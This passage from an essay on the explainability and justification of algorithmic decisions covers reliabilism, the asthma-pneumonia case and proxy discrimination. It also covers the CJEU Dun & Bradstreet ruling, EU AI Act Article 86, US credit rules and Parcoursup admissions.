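An observer can criticise this queue without knowing anything about the model. Suppose 50 kidneys are available, and a transplant adds 25 years of life for each younger patient and 10 for each older one. This queue would add 500 years of life in total, while the reverse order would add 1,250. This queue also gives every kidney to a White patient. The older patients might need a transplant more urgently, so the hospital should also compare how long each group could survive without one. But the hospital would need a very strong reason to defend this result, and Babic and colleagues find it hard to see what that reason could be.

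They consider the defence that the hospital drew the order by lot. Some people would accept a fair lottery whatever its result, but the outcome is strong evidence that there wasn't one. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose which 50 of the 100 positions go to White patients. A fair lottery makes them all equally likely, so the chance that it would put all the White patients first is about 1 in 10²⁹. Babic and colleagues also think a lottery would ordinarily be the wrong way to allocate organs, although it might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency.

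Race, age and health coincide perfectly in this queue, so the outcome doesn't show whether the system favoured White, older or sicker patients. To tell these possibilities apart, the hospital could change only the race in Tom's record and run the system again. If Tom moved up the queue, the hospital would have learned part of what produced his position, without anyone having to understand the calculation. Checking a justification thoroughly can therefore provide some explanation too.

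Unequal outcomes can also have innocent or troubling causes. Babic and colleagues imagine a flu outbreak in which a hospital treats the sickest patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. The hospital's criterion may still be sound if the White patients really are sicker, but if its measure misses severe illness in Black patients, the criterion fails to select the sickest patients. The refusal rates are the same in both cases, but doctors could find out which explanation is right by examining the refused patients again.

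A balanced outcome can also hide a problem. Suppose the hospital notices the imbalance and switches to treating the poorest patients, most of whom are Black. The treated group may end up racially balanced, but the hospital has changed its rule partway through, and Babic and colleagues think it should at least disclose the switch and the reason for it. They leave open whether a justification should rest on outcomes, on the process, or on both. This question matters a great deal for opaque models, because the hospital can inspect the outcomes but may know only which criterion it wanted the model to follow, not which one the model follows.

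They also think that people, not machines, should produce these justifications. A machine could find out what most people believe is right, but slavery would still have been wrong if everyone had supported it.

### Reliabilism about algorithms

Babic and colleagues ask for reliability as well as ethical justification. According to reliabilism, a theory of knowledge associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, someone's belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if they can't say how the process works.

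*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this view with a novice and an expert bird-watcher who both see a pink-spotted flycatcher. Both identify it correctly, but the novice is guessing, while the expert is matching the bird against years of experience. Only the expert's belief is justified, even though the expert couldn't describe the mental process in detail. Similarly, if a neural network trained on millions of bird pictures nearly always names the right species, people are justified in believing its output without knowing which patterns it uses.

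Smart and colleagues think that people who rely on machine learning already take this attitude, usually without realising it. They accept that a reliable process can sometimes fail. For example, dragonflies find water by the way it polarises light. This usually works, but oil polarises light even more strongly, so they sometimes land in oil and get stuck.

Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has developed a version for algorithms called computational reliabilism. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defines it as the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm is one that gives true outputs most of the time, by which Durán means that it tends to do so across a suitable range of cases, not just that it has a good record so far.

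People can't observe a tendency directly, so Durán looks for signs of it. Some are technical, such as low error rates and tests on new data. Others concern how well the algorithm fits scientific knowledge, including its builders' expertise. The rest are social, such as debate among researchers and attempts to repeat the results. People judge a microscope similarly, by the optics behind its design, the skill of its users and other scientists' scrutiny of what they report.

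Durán's example of a failure shows why accuracy isn't enough. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without criminal convictions. The network sorted faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" and scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it ranked one group above the other. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests it had found a real pattern in the photographs. But Durán denies that anyone is justified in believing a person is a criminal because of their face. Crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to any accepted theory of crime.

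This lets reliabilism avoid an embarrassing conclusion but makes the theory more demanding. If the network's outputs were true most of the time on suitable new cases, Durán's short definition would seem to justify believing them. To reject them, he has to rely on background knowledge about what faces can reveal. He still doesn't need an explanation of the network's calculation, because knowing that its only input is faces is enough to raise the objection.

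Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that reliability can justify outputs better than transparency can. If a second algorithm explains the first, people need a reason to trust the second, and adding a third would raise the same problem. Buijsman replies that the regress can stop because people already understand how many explanation tools work and can sometimes confirm that their output is correct. The regress doesn't arise for the loan tree, which needs no second algorithm to represent it.

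### London on medicine

The philosopher Alex John London uses medical practice to question whether doctors should insist on explanations. Buijsman reports London's points that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and that lithium has stabilised patients' moods for half a century although its workings remain uncertain. Doctors have also harmed patients by choosing treatments based on convincing theories that later proved false. London concludes that doctors should judge algorithms as they judge drugs, by testing how well they work.

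Buijsman objects that a drug isn't itself a decision, and that a doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain the decision to prescribe it, for instance by saying that it helped patients with similar symptoms in trials. London could answer that a doctor can give the same sort of reason for following an algorithm that has done well in trials. But that reason supports following the algorithm in general. It doesn't help a doctor who has noticed something unusual about a patient tell whether the algorithm took that into account.

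Critics of interpretability have warned that preferring a readable but less accurate system could be a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate opaque ones. This preference could affect patients. Suppose doctors alone are right in 85 per cent of cases, an opaque system in 92 and a readable one in 90. If doctors follow the opaque system half the time and the readable one nine times in ten, regardless of the case, the results are

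opaque: 0.5 × 92 + 0.5 × 85 = 88.5 per cent
readable: 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 85 = 89.5 per cent

The less accurate system then helps more patients, but only if doctors follow it more often. In the apartment experiments, laypeople followed a readable model no more closely than an opaque one, so someone would have to test the assumption on doctors.

### Krishnan on the purpose of interpretability

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that interpretability is often the wrong goal because people want it as a means to other ends, which they can achieve in other ways. As Buijsman reports her argument, a system's reliability can justify believing its outputs. To detect discrimination, people can examine a model's outcomes and training data or test it on artificial cases. She regards interpretability as "one tool among many" for this purpose, but accepts that it may matter more for scientific discovery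 and public acceptance.

Krishnan also thinks that to combine a model's output with other evidence, people need to know which factors the model tracks, but not each step of its calculation. Suppose a loan officer relies on an interview and a model relies on bank records. Each predicts repayment correctly in 80 per cent of cases, half of all applicants would repay, and the two make unrelated mistakes. They are both right in 64 per cent of cases and both wrong in 4 per cent, so when they agree, they are right about 94 per cent of the time (64 / 68). If both relied on the same bank records, their agreement would be much weaker evidence that they were right.

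When they disagree, each is right half the time, so the bank can't use their records to choose between them. Buijsman thinks people need reasons in such cases. If two colleagues disagree, they ask each other why, and one may discover that the other has misread a document. Someone who knows only which factors a model considered can't tell whether it used them sensibly in the disputed case.

### Individual cases and rare errors

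A system may also be reliable on average but unreliable for some people. Suppose a model is right for 891 of 900 ordinary applicants and 59 of 100 with unusual finances. It is right in 95 per cent of cases overall, but it does little better than a coin toss for applicants with unusual finances.

A reliabilist can reply that the bank should measure reliability separately for unusual applicants, or use software that detects them. Buijsman expects Krishnan to suggest such software, but points out that it doesn't show which 59 outputs are right. Knowing how the model reached them might help someone with enough expertise to judge its reasoning. He admits that it will partly take experiments to find out whether people catch more mistakes this way, and the experiments on the apartment model were not encouraging.

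Smart and colleagues object more broadly that a risk score might correctly predict how many of 10,000 prisoners the police will arrest again without showing why any particular prisoner would be among them. The same is true of the four-line CORELS rule list, which also treats each person as a member of a group. The list shows prisoners which group they are in, but not that they personally will reoffend.

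The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that a few errors can be serious enough to defeat a claim to reliability, however well the system performs on average. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed about 37 seconds after launch because its guidance software converted a number to a format too small to hold it. The software had worked in Ariane 4. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, considers the objection a serious challenge. He replies that such errors happen when a sign of reliability is missing, incorrect or inadequate, and that people should then be ready to suspend or revise their judgement of the algorithm. Formal verification, which checks software mathematically, would have caught the Ariane error.

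His answer is convincing for known kinds of error, but people may recognise a missing check only after an accident. The danger of an error also depends on how much people rely on the algorithm. Durán notes that forensic experts can tolerate an occasional mistake by face-recognition software if DNA evidence can correct it. The same mistake is much more dangerous when the software provides the main evidence against a suspect.

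### Changing conditions

A process can be reliable in one place or period and unreliable in another. Durán mentions Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. He concludes that an algorithm may be only locally reliable.

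Smart and colleagues therefore advise organisations to keep checking that a model still fits the people it serves. But the results can arrive late. A bank that makes five-year loans may need years to discover that its model no longer works, and by then it will have used the model on thousands more applicants.

Understanding a model can give earlier warning that it will fail. Anyone who knows that a face-recognition system relies on the shape of the mouth can predict that it will fail when people start wearing masks. Similarly, if wages and prices rise by 20 per cent, a reader of the loan tree can see that its cut-off of 1,200 euros is now worth only 1,000 euros at the old prices. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote raises the related concern that opacity may make it harder to ensure that medical models work beyond the cases used to develop them. A reliabilist can welcome such understanding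 as further evidence about reliability, but must then accept that explanation sometimes helps to justify an output.

### Accurate but unfair

A model can also treat two groups unequally while being equally accurate for both. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 50 would repay. The model makes ten mistakes in each group, so it is 90 per cent accurate for both. In the first group, all ten mistakes are refusals of people who would have repaid, while in the second, all ten are loans to people who don't repay. The model therefore wrongly refuses a fifth of the people who would have repaid in the first group and none in the second.

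Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing a model's output, but deny that it morally justifies acting on that output when the consequences are serious. They argue that acting is justified only if people can challenge the decision and someone is accountable for it. To meet these conditions, they propose a "wrapper" of human procedures around the model, which need not include an explanation of its calculations.

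Durán and Jongsma agree that a reliable output is necessary but not sufficient to justify what a doctor does, and that doctors still have to deliberate about it. Babic and colleagues agree, since they ask for an ethical justification as well as reliability. The objection therefore defeats the claim that accuracy alone justifies a decision, but none of them makes that claim.

Smart and colleagues argue that a prisoner can't present extenuating circumstances to a risk model because the model is opaque. But the CORELS list is completely readable and can't use that information either, because its only inputs are age, sex and prior offences. With either model, the prisoner needs a judge who will listen and has the power to depart from the prediction.

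## The view that justification depends on explanation

A judge who is thinking of departing from a risk prediction needs to know what the prediction already takes into account. Some lawyers and philosophers claim more generally that people need an explanation of a decision to judge whether it is justified.

### Knowing what a decision rests on

The argument has three premises:

- A decision is justified only if it rests on acceptable grounds.
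- Nobody can tell whether its grounds are acceptable without knowing what they are.
- An account of what a decision actually rested on is an explanation.

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) quotes a version of this argument by the legal scholar Pauline Kim. She writes that an interpretable model at least lets people discuss whether the attributes it relies on are acceptable, which they can't do if the model isn't interpretable. Selbst and Barocas agree that explanations are necessary for evaluating decisions but don't think they are enough.

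The conclusion is only about telling whether a decision is justified, since a refusal can be justified even if nobody has explained it.

The most disputed premise is that a decision has to rest on acceptable grounds. Babic and colleagues would accept a loan refusal that good reasons support, even if something else produced it. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant because of their accent, and the applicant is about to lose their job. The job loss is a good reason to refuse, but the officer will also refuse the next person with that accent, whose job may be secure. The actual grounds matter because they determine what happens in other cases.

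If there are enough of those other cases, they will show up in the officer's record, as someone who prefers to judge by outcomes can point out. But the applicant may also feel wronged by the original refusal, even though a fair officer would have refused too, and we can't tell from later cases whether that complaint is sound.

### A ban on using race

A law that bars lenders from using race tests the argument well, because it restricts the grounds for a decision, not only its results. Even Babic and colleagues, who would judge a queue for kidney transplants without explaining the model, suggest that race should perhaps never be a factor in who gets a kidney.

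The simplest statistic is the share of each racial group that gets a loan. Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to each of two banks:

| | Cut-off for group A | Cut-off for group B | Loans to group A | Loans to group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with one cut-off | 1,200 euros | 1,200 euros | 80 | 50 |
| Bank with two cut-offs | 1,200 euros | 1,000 euros | 80 | 80 |

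The bank with one cut-off ignores race, but it lends to fewer people in group B because fewer of them earn 1,200 euros. The bank with two cut-offs lends equally only because it uses race. An inspector who saw only the number of loans to each group would wrongly suspect the bank with one cut-off.

Comparing similar applicants works better. At the bank with two cut-offs, someone in group B who earns 1,100 euros gets a loan, while someone in group A with the same income and record doesn't. An inspector who can run the model can also change the race in an application and see whether the output changes. If x stands for all the other inputs, a model f ignores race when

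f(x, A) = f(x, B) for every x

Running 10,000 applications both ways checks 10,000 values of x, but the model might still use race for an unusual combination that the inspector didn't try. Anyone who reads the loan tree can see that it never tests for race, so they know it doesn't use race for any possible applicant.

This gives the tree little advantage, though. If a bank never gives its neural network the applicant's race, the network can't use it directly, and the inspector can confirm this from the list of inputs. To check for direct use of race, the inspector therefore needs some access to the process, but doesn't need to understand the network's calculation.

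### Inputs that stand in for race

A model that doesn't take race as an input may still use other inputs that carry the same information. Suppose the bank's decision tree tests which district an applicant lives in, and 90 per cent of applicants from the north of the city belong to group B, while 90 per cent of those from the south belong to group A. Someone reading the tree will see the test, but the tree doesn't show the racial makeup of each district, or whether district predicts repayment for reasons unrelated to race.

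The bank's repayment records can help. District would look like a useful input in both of these situations:

| Share who repay | Repayment differs by race | Repayment differs by district |
|---|---|---|
| Group A in the south | 90% | 90% |
| Group A in the north | 90% | 70% |
| Group B in the south | 70% | 90% |
| Group B in the north | 70% | 70% |
| Everyone in the south | 88% | 90% |
| Everyone in the north | 72% | 70% |

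If repayment differs by race and not by district, district adds no information once the bank knows an applicant's race, so it works only as a stand-in for race. If repayment does differ by district, perhaps because a large employer in the north has closed, district predicts repayment equally well within each racial group. Group B would still lose more loans than group A if the bank used district, and the bank would have to defend that too.

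An inspector needs the tree to see which input to investigate and the records to see what that input contributes. With an opaque model that has hundreds of inputs, the inspector might never think to investigate district. The model might also combine many inputs that each reveal little about race but together reveal a lot.

Selbst and Barocas discuss a harder case, invented by James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich, in which a model selects job applicants by their musical taste. Musical taste correlates with both job performance and membership of a legally protected group. Grimmelmann and Westreich propose that if nobody can say why musical taste should predict performance, the law should presume that it stands in for group membership unless the employer proves otherwise.

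Selbst and Barocas object that some unknown characteristic might affect both musical taste and job performance. An employer could then lose the case even though the model didn't rely on group membership. The presumption gives employers a reason to investigate their models, but it treats ignorance about a correlation as a sign of discrimination.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The asthma error mentioned earlier goes back to the mid-1990s, when a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals would then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had an 86 per cent chance of ranking a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression. But the researchers decided that the networks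 were too risky to use on patients, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

They had also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the researchers asked doctors about this rule at their next meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia, so hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often directly to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek treatment sooner. These patients received such good care that fewer of them died.

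Some invented figures show why the rule was dangerous. Suppose that of 100 pneumonia patients with asthma, 20 would die if the hospital sent them home, but only 5 die in intensive care. Suppose also that 11 per cent of other pneumonia patients die. Because all 100 patients with asthma receive intensive care, the records show a death rate of 5 per cent, and a model trained on them predicts that patients with asthma are at lower risk than the others. If the hospital sends such patients home because of this prediction, they lose the treatment that made it accurate, and 20 of them die.

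The rule was true of the data and easy to explain, but unsafe to act on. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed the danger. Those with asthma would also have received intensive care, so the rule would have made the predictions more accurate.

A reliabilist can answer that this is the wrong test, because it measures how well the model predicts deaths under existing treatment, not what would happen if doctors followed it. Durán also counts fit with scientific knowledge as a sign of reliability, and the asthma rule conflicts with what doctors know. These are good answers, but someone has to notice the conflict first, and the accuracy figures did not reveal it.

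Reading the rule drew attention to the problem. The researchers could also have found it by running a neural network on the same patient with and without asthma. They assumed that the networks had learned the pattern too, and they knew how to correct it, for example by retraining without the asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Perhaps pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, and a network would recommend sending them home.

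The dataset that Caruana and colleagues later used had 46 inputs. Testing each input separately would be easy, but there are 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three, and doctors would have to judge whether each result made sense. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by setting one weight to zero or a positive number.

Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with ten pairwise terms on this dataset of 14,199 patients. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and the opaque methods they tried. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but said that someone would have to investigate before removing or editing the terms.

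Doctors needed medical knowledge to interpret the model's negative weight on asthma. The weight would look the same whether asthma protects people, which no doctor believes, or hospitals treat asthma patients better. Caruana and colleagues warn that their model isn't causal and that its curves could change if they added or removed other inputs. The doctors knew that asthma is dangerous and knew how hospitals respond to it, so they could see that the pattern would disappear if hospitals acted on it.

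Whether the rule needs correcting also depends on its use. According to *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), a set of slides, the uncorrected model is right for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to patients under the care they normally get, but it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. The explanation of the model's output is the same in both cases, but it's a good reason only for the insurer.

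The case supports the argument that justification depends on explanation, but an explanation is useful only to someone who knows enough to question it. Some readers may not question it. In the apartment experiments, seeing the model's weights made people less likely to correct a mistake.

### Rules that people can follow but not make sense of

The doctors recognised the asthma rule as a problem because they knew how asthma affects patients. Selbst and Barocas imagine that the model had instead relied on whether patients had skin cancer. Doctors could understand this rule just as easily, but they might not know whether it reflected a coincidence or a real medical connection.

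Selbst and Barocas therefore distinguish two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can follow them. It is nonintuitive if people can follow its rules but can't find a sensible account of why the statistical relationships behind them exist. They avoid the word "counterintuitive" because it suggests that the relationships contradict intuition, whereas here intuition gives no guidance. Replacing a neural network with a small tree solves the first problem, but the tree may still be nonintuitive, for example if it tests for skin cancer.

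A plausible story about why a correlation holds can sound convincing without any evidence. Kim cites a study in which employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. An executive at the company involved suggested that these employees were informed consumers who made active choices, which may be true. Selbst and Barocas noticed the problem in their own writing about an image classifier that used snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. They disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow until they checked the source, and they realised that the story would have been equally convincing with either animal.

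When people have no reliable explanation for a strange rule, they tend to apply a general policy to such rules. Developers who ask experts to inspect a model usually remove the rules that look wrong and may keep the ones nobody understands. Kim, like Grimmelmann and Westreich, would presume against rules nobody understands that disadvantage a protected group. Keeping strange rules risks acting on coincidences, while discarding them loses some of the discoveries that make machine learning valuable. Allowing only causal relationships wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as hard to understand.

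Selbst and Barocas conclude that people should ask why the model has these rules, and that the answer lies in how an organisation developed and used it. A lender, for example, might want to minimise defaults, maximise profit or reach people whom other lenders overlook. Its records should cover:

- the goals and values behind the model
- the constraints on the developers, such as cost, privacy and a shortage of skilled staff
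- how these goals and constraints shaped the model, including the options that developers rejected
- how staff use its outputs.

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, makes a similar point about Nora, a competent candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects. A list of the features that counted against her doesn't show why anyone should trust the prediction. She might also need to know who was in the training data, why the developers chose to represent candidates by those features, and how the algorithm learned from them.

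Records like these could show that the developers had looked for errors in the data and confirmed the pattern at other hospitals, which is the kind of evidence a reliabilist wants. They wouldn't explain why skin cancer affects pneumonia. Selbst and Barocas thus accept that careful development can sometimes justify a rule nobody understands. But a company writes its own records and wants to appear careful, so the records are more convincing when an outsider can check them.

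### Zerilli on how much explanation is enough

The dependence argument doesn't specify how detailed an explanation has to be. Zerilli (2022) argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that people can often assess a decision from a short account of aims and reasons, without knowing the system's inner workings. If a town council bans tall buildings, residents want to know, for instance, that the council wished to protect recreation areas and believed the ban would do so. They don't ask for scans of the members' brains. Zerilli sees no general reason to ask for more from a neural network that takes an official's place, since both brains and networks are too complex for people to follow.

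Zerilli adopts Dennett's intentional stance, so he can describe a network as having beliefs and desires without claiming that it literally has them. The account must also track the system's behaviour, meaning that people can use it to predict outputs, including for new cases. He would require these predictions to be at least as accurate as the ones people can make from the reasons human officials give.

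One of his examples is a network that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. Suppose it treats prisoners over 21 as high risk if their offence rates above 8 out of 10 for seriousness, and otherwise gives a low score to those who have behaved well and have few earlier offences. Anyone who knows this can predict a low score for a well-behaved first offender aged 18 whose offence rates a 7. If a description like this revealed that the network associated Hispanic heritage with criminality, a prisoner could challenge the score without knowing any of the network's weights.

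Zerilli admits that people also need knowledge of the subject, such as fair sentencing or prudent lending, to judge whether the reasons are good. He thinks a deeper explanation is necessary when the short account predicts badly or the system malfunctions. He agrees with Selbst and Barocas that even a full account of the system may not be enough when the correlations are strange.

The ban on using race exposes a weakness in Zerilli's position. Rudin complained that ProPublica's model of COMPAS included race, when COMPAS itself might use age and criminal history instead. Zerilli grants that citing race would then be somewhat misleading, but he thinks the account would still be valuable if it predicted the scores accurately, because it would draw attention to how age and criminal history correlate with race. That is useful to someone studying which groups get high scores. But a court enforcing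 the ban needs to know whether the system used race, and accurate predictions might not show this, since an account citing race might predict the scores as well as one citing age and criminal history.

To distinguish between the two accounts, someone would have to test them on people whose race and criminal history don't fit the usual correlation, or change race in the inputs and rerun the system. Zerilli's requirement that an account predict new cases could include such tests. An account that passed them would come much closer to describing what the system responds to, though it still wouldn't reveal the network's calculations.

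### Acting on rules and contesting them

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends explanation by appealing to people's interest in being able to act on the rules that apply to them and to contest those rules. This interest gives the refused applicant a reason to want an explanation even if an inspector has confirmed that the loan tree is fair. An applicant who doesn't know about the 1,200-euro cut-off can't decide whether to wait for a pay rise before applying again. The dependence argument doesn't cover this interest, because its requirement would be met even if only the inspector understood the tree.

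People need different information to act on a rule than to contest it. An applicant who wants a loan only needs to know that another 100 euros a month would be enough, but one who wants to argue that the cut-off is unfair to people who pay no rent needs to know that the bank applies it to everyone, and why. Selbst and Barocas report that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who recommend explanations of the first kind, concede that contesting a decision probably requires understanding its logic. Selbst and Barocas add that advice on getting a better result takes the rule for granted and shifts responsibility for bad results from the designers to the people affected.

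People can have an interest in acting on a rule even when nobody can change the input, as with age. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, points out that someone refused health insurance because of an existing illness can still look for a different insurer or vote for a change in the healthcare system. An organisation that offers only good outcome statistics does not meet this interest, however fair its decisions are.

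### What outcomes can settle

Taylor nevertheless recommends judging opaque systems by their outcomes. She thinks that asking an automated system for its reasons is as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained on you. The company behind the system has reasons, but often keeps them secret. She argues that consistently favouring the rich or reinforcing racist judicial policies is enough to make a system objectionable, whatever produced those results. Many harms are unintended, so it would be a mistake to wait for proof of a bad motive.

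Outcomes can be a convincing way to find fault with a system, but it's harder to use them to show that a system is acceptable. Taylor admits that it's unclear how well a focus on outcomes can serve fairness and autonomy. In her mortgage example, a bank refuses an applicant who has no long history of borrowing. The bank may count this history because it is a sign of responsible borrowing, or only because it correlates with wealth, a reason Taylor considers less fair. Both reasons could lead to the same refusals.

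The disagreement therefore depends partly on what an organisation claims when it justifies its decisions:

| The organisation's claim | Evidence needed to check it |
|---|---|
| Few of our borrowers default. | Repayment records |
| We lend to both groups at similar rates. | Numbers of applications and loans |
| Race is not an input. | The list of inputs |
| District does not stand in for race. | The model's use of district, and repayment records that include race |
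| We count loan history because it shows responsible borrowing. | Records of why the developers included it, and tests of whether it predicts repayment among equally wealthy people |
| Patients we send home will be safe. | Knowledge of how earlier patients were treated, or a trial |

Observed outcomes are enough to justify claims about outcomes, but decisions affect which outcomes anyone sees. A bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could lend to a random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse, accept the losses and compare the results with its predictions. If the predictions were right, the bank would have good evidence for its cut-off even if nobody could explain why it worked.

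A hospital can't send a random sample of asthma patients home to see how many die. Caruana and colleagues note that it's usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to get better data. The hospital therefore has to find the asthma rule before acting on it, and for that it needs a way to see what the model relies on and a doctor who knows how the patients in the records were treated.

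## What people subject to automated decisions are owed

An applicant refused a loan can rarely inspect the bank's model or repayment records, so what they learn depends largely on what the law requires the bank to tell them. Lawmakers could require the bank to disclose its formula, explain the refusal in terms the applicant understands, or give good reasons for it. European and American law mostly require an explanation.

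### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight.

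Suppose the company turns age, address and sex into values from 0 to 100, averages them, and passes anyone who scores at least 50. If CK's values are 60, 20 and 40, she scores 40 and fails. She can't learn from the equal weights alone that her address lowered her score most, or that an address value of 50 would have been enough to pass.

The score CK received also suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal. An expert appointed by a Vienna court said she should receive the data used, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert said the company should also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

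In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, because its main purpose is to let her state her view and contest the decision. The court said a company can't meet this duty by "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" or by describing every step in detail. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

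Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company that claims this must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria couldn't keep a general rule that denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Vienna court still had to decide CK's case, but the interpretation binds other national courts facing the same issue.

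### Can a bank just send the model?

After this ruling, a bank probably couldn't meet its duty by sending the applicant a linear model of 200 weights or a tree with 1,024 leaves, even though either would be perfectly faithful. This suggests that a model of a readable type isn't always its own explanation. The court was discussing complex formulas, so a bank might still be able to send something as short as the loan tree.

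The ruling is compatible with Rudin's claim that readable models give faithful explanations, but it also requires that the person who receives the explanation be able to understand it. Even a short formula can fail to meet this requirement. In the apartment experiments, people who saw a model's eight weights predicted its output less accurately than people who saw none of them.

A path through a large decision tree may also fail, because it lists every step. The court's suggestion about different data is closer to describing a minimal change, such as "another 100 euros a month would have got you the loan". A bank using a neural network could give the same explanation, so the ruling doesn't oblige banks to use simple models. But the words "actually applied" count against explaining a decision to applicants with a second model that only imitates the first, although the court didn't discuss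 such methods.

CK has a right to an explanation, but that doesn't include a right to hear why her address should count against her. The GDPR does restrict some grounds for decisions. For example, fully automated decisions generally can't be based on sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health. But in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) point out that the GDPR contains no explicit duty to justify a decision. They add that the EU's newer AI Act refers to accountability, a closely related idea, but doesn't require a justification either.

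### When a person makes the final decision

If a loan officer considers the tree's output before deciding, the decision may not be fully automated, and the GDPR right may not apply. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* helps fill this gap. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Someone who thinks such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use these systems, says this right adds to the GDPR and applies even when a person is involved in the decision.

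The system's role matters because the path through the tree may not explain what the officer did. If the tree's output was "grant" but the officer refused the application because the applicant's employer was about to close, the applicant needs to know that the officer overruled the tree.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The official text on EUR-Lex postpones many duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For systems such as credit scoring, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it still applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the Omnibus didn't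 change the dates of duties it doesn't specifically address.

The right to an explanation is therefore already formally in force. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a credit model as high-risk is in the postponed part of the Act. A bank could argue that nobody can use the right against it until December 2027. An applicant could reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted that result.

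### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled refused credit applicants to the specific reasons since the 1970s, whether a person or a model makes the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons, which must be factors they actually considered. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

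This duty requires a faithful explanation, but the explanation can contain very little detail. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, lenders needn't describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A bank using the loan tree could therefore give "income" as its reason without mentioning the 1,200-euro threshold. An applicant with three defaults and an income of 1,100 euros might be told only about the defaults, although clearing them wouldn't be enough to get the loan.

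The Act also forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race and sex. But the letter to the applicant doesn't have to show that the lender obeyed this rule or that its income test is sensible.

### Places at French universities

University admissions in France show that a correct explanation can leave people unconvinced. Tajouri and colleagues studied Parcoursup, the national platform for first-year places. Under its predecessor, applicants ranked up to 24 choices, and oversubscribed courses such as law and medicine often had to draw lots between equally good candidates. In December 2017 France's highest administrative court found that the lotteries had no legal basis, and Parcoursup replaced the old system in 2018.

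Parcoursup applicants submit up to ten choices without ranking them. Tajouri and colleagues report that the platform then uses the Gale–Shapley algorithm, a method for matching two groups according to their preferences. In one version, it works like this:

- Each course ranks its applicants and offers its places to those at the top.
- Applicants with several offers keep the one they like best and give up the rest.
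- Each course offers its released places to the next people on its list, and the process repeats until nobody releases a place.

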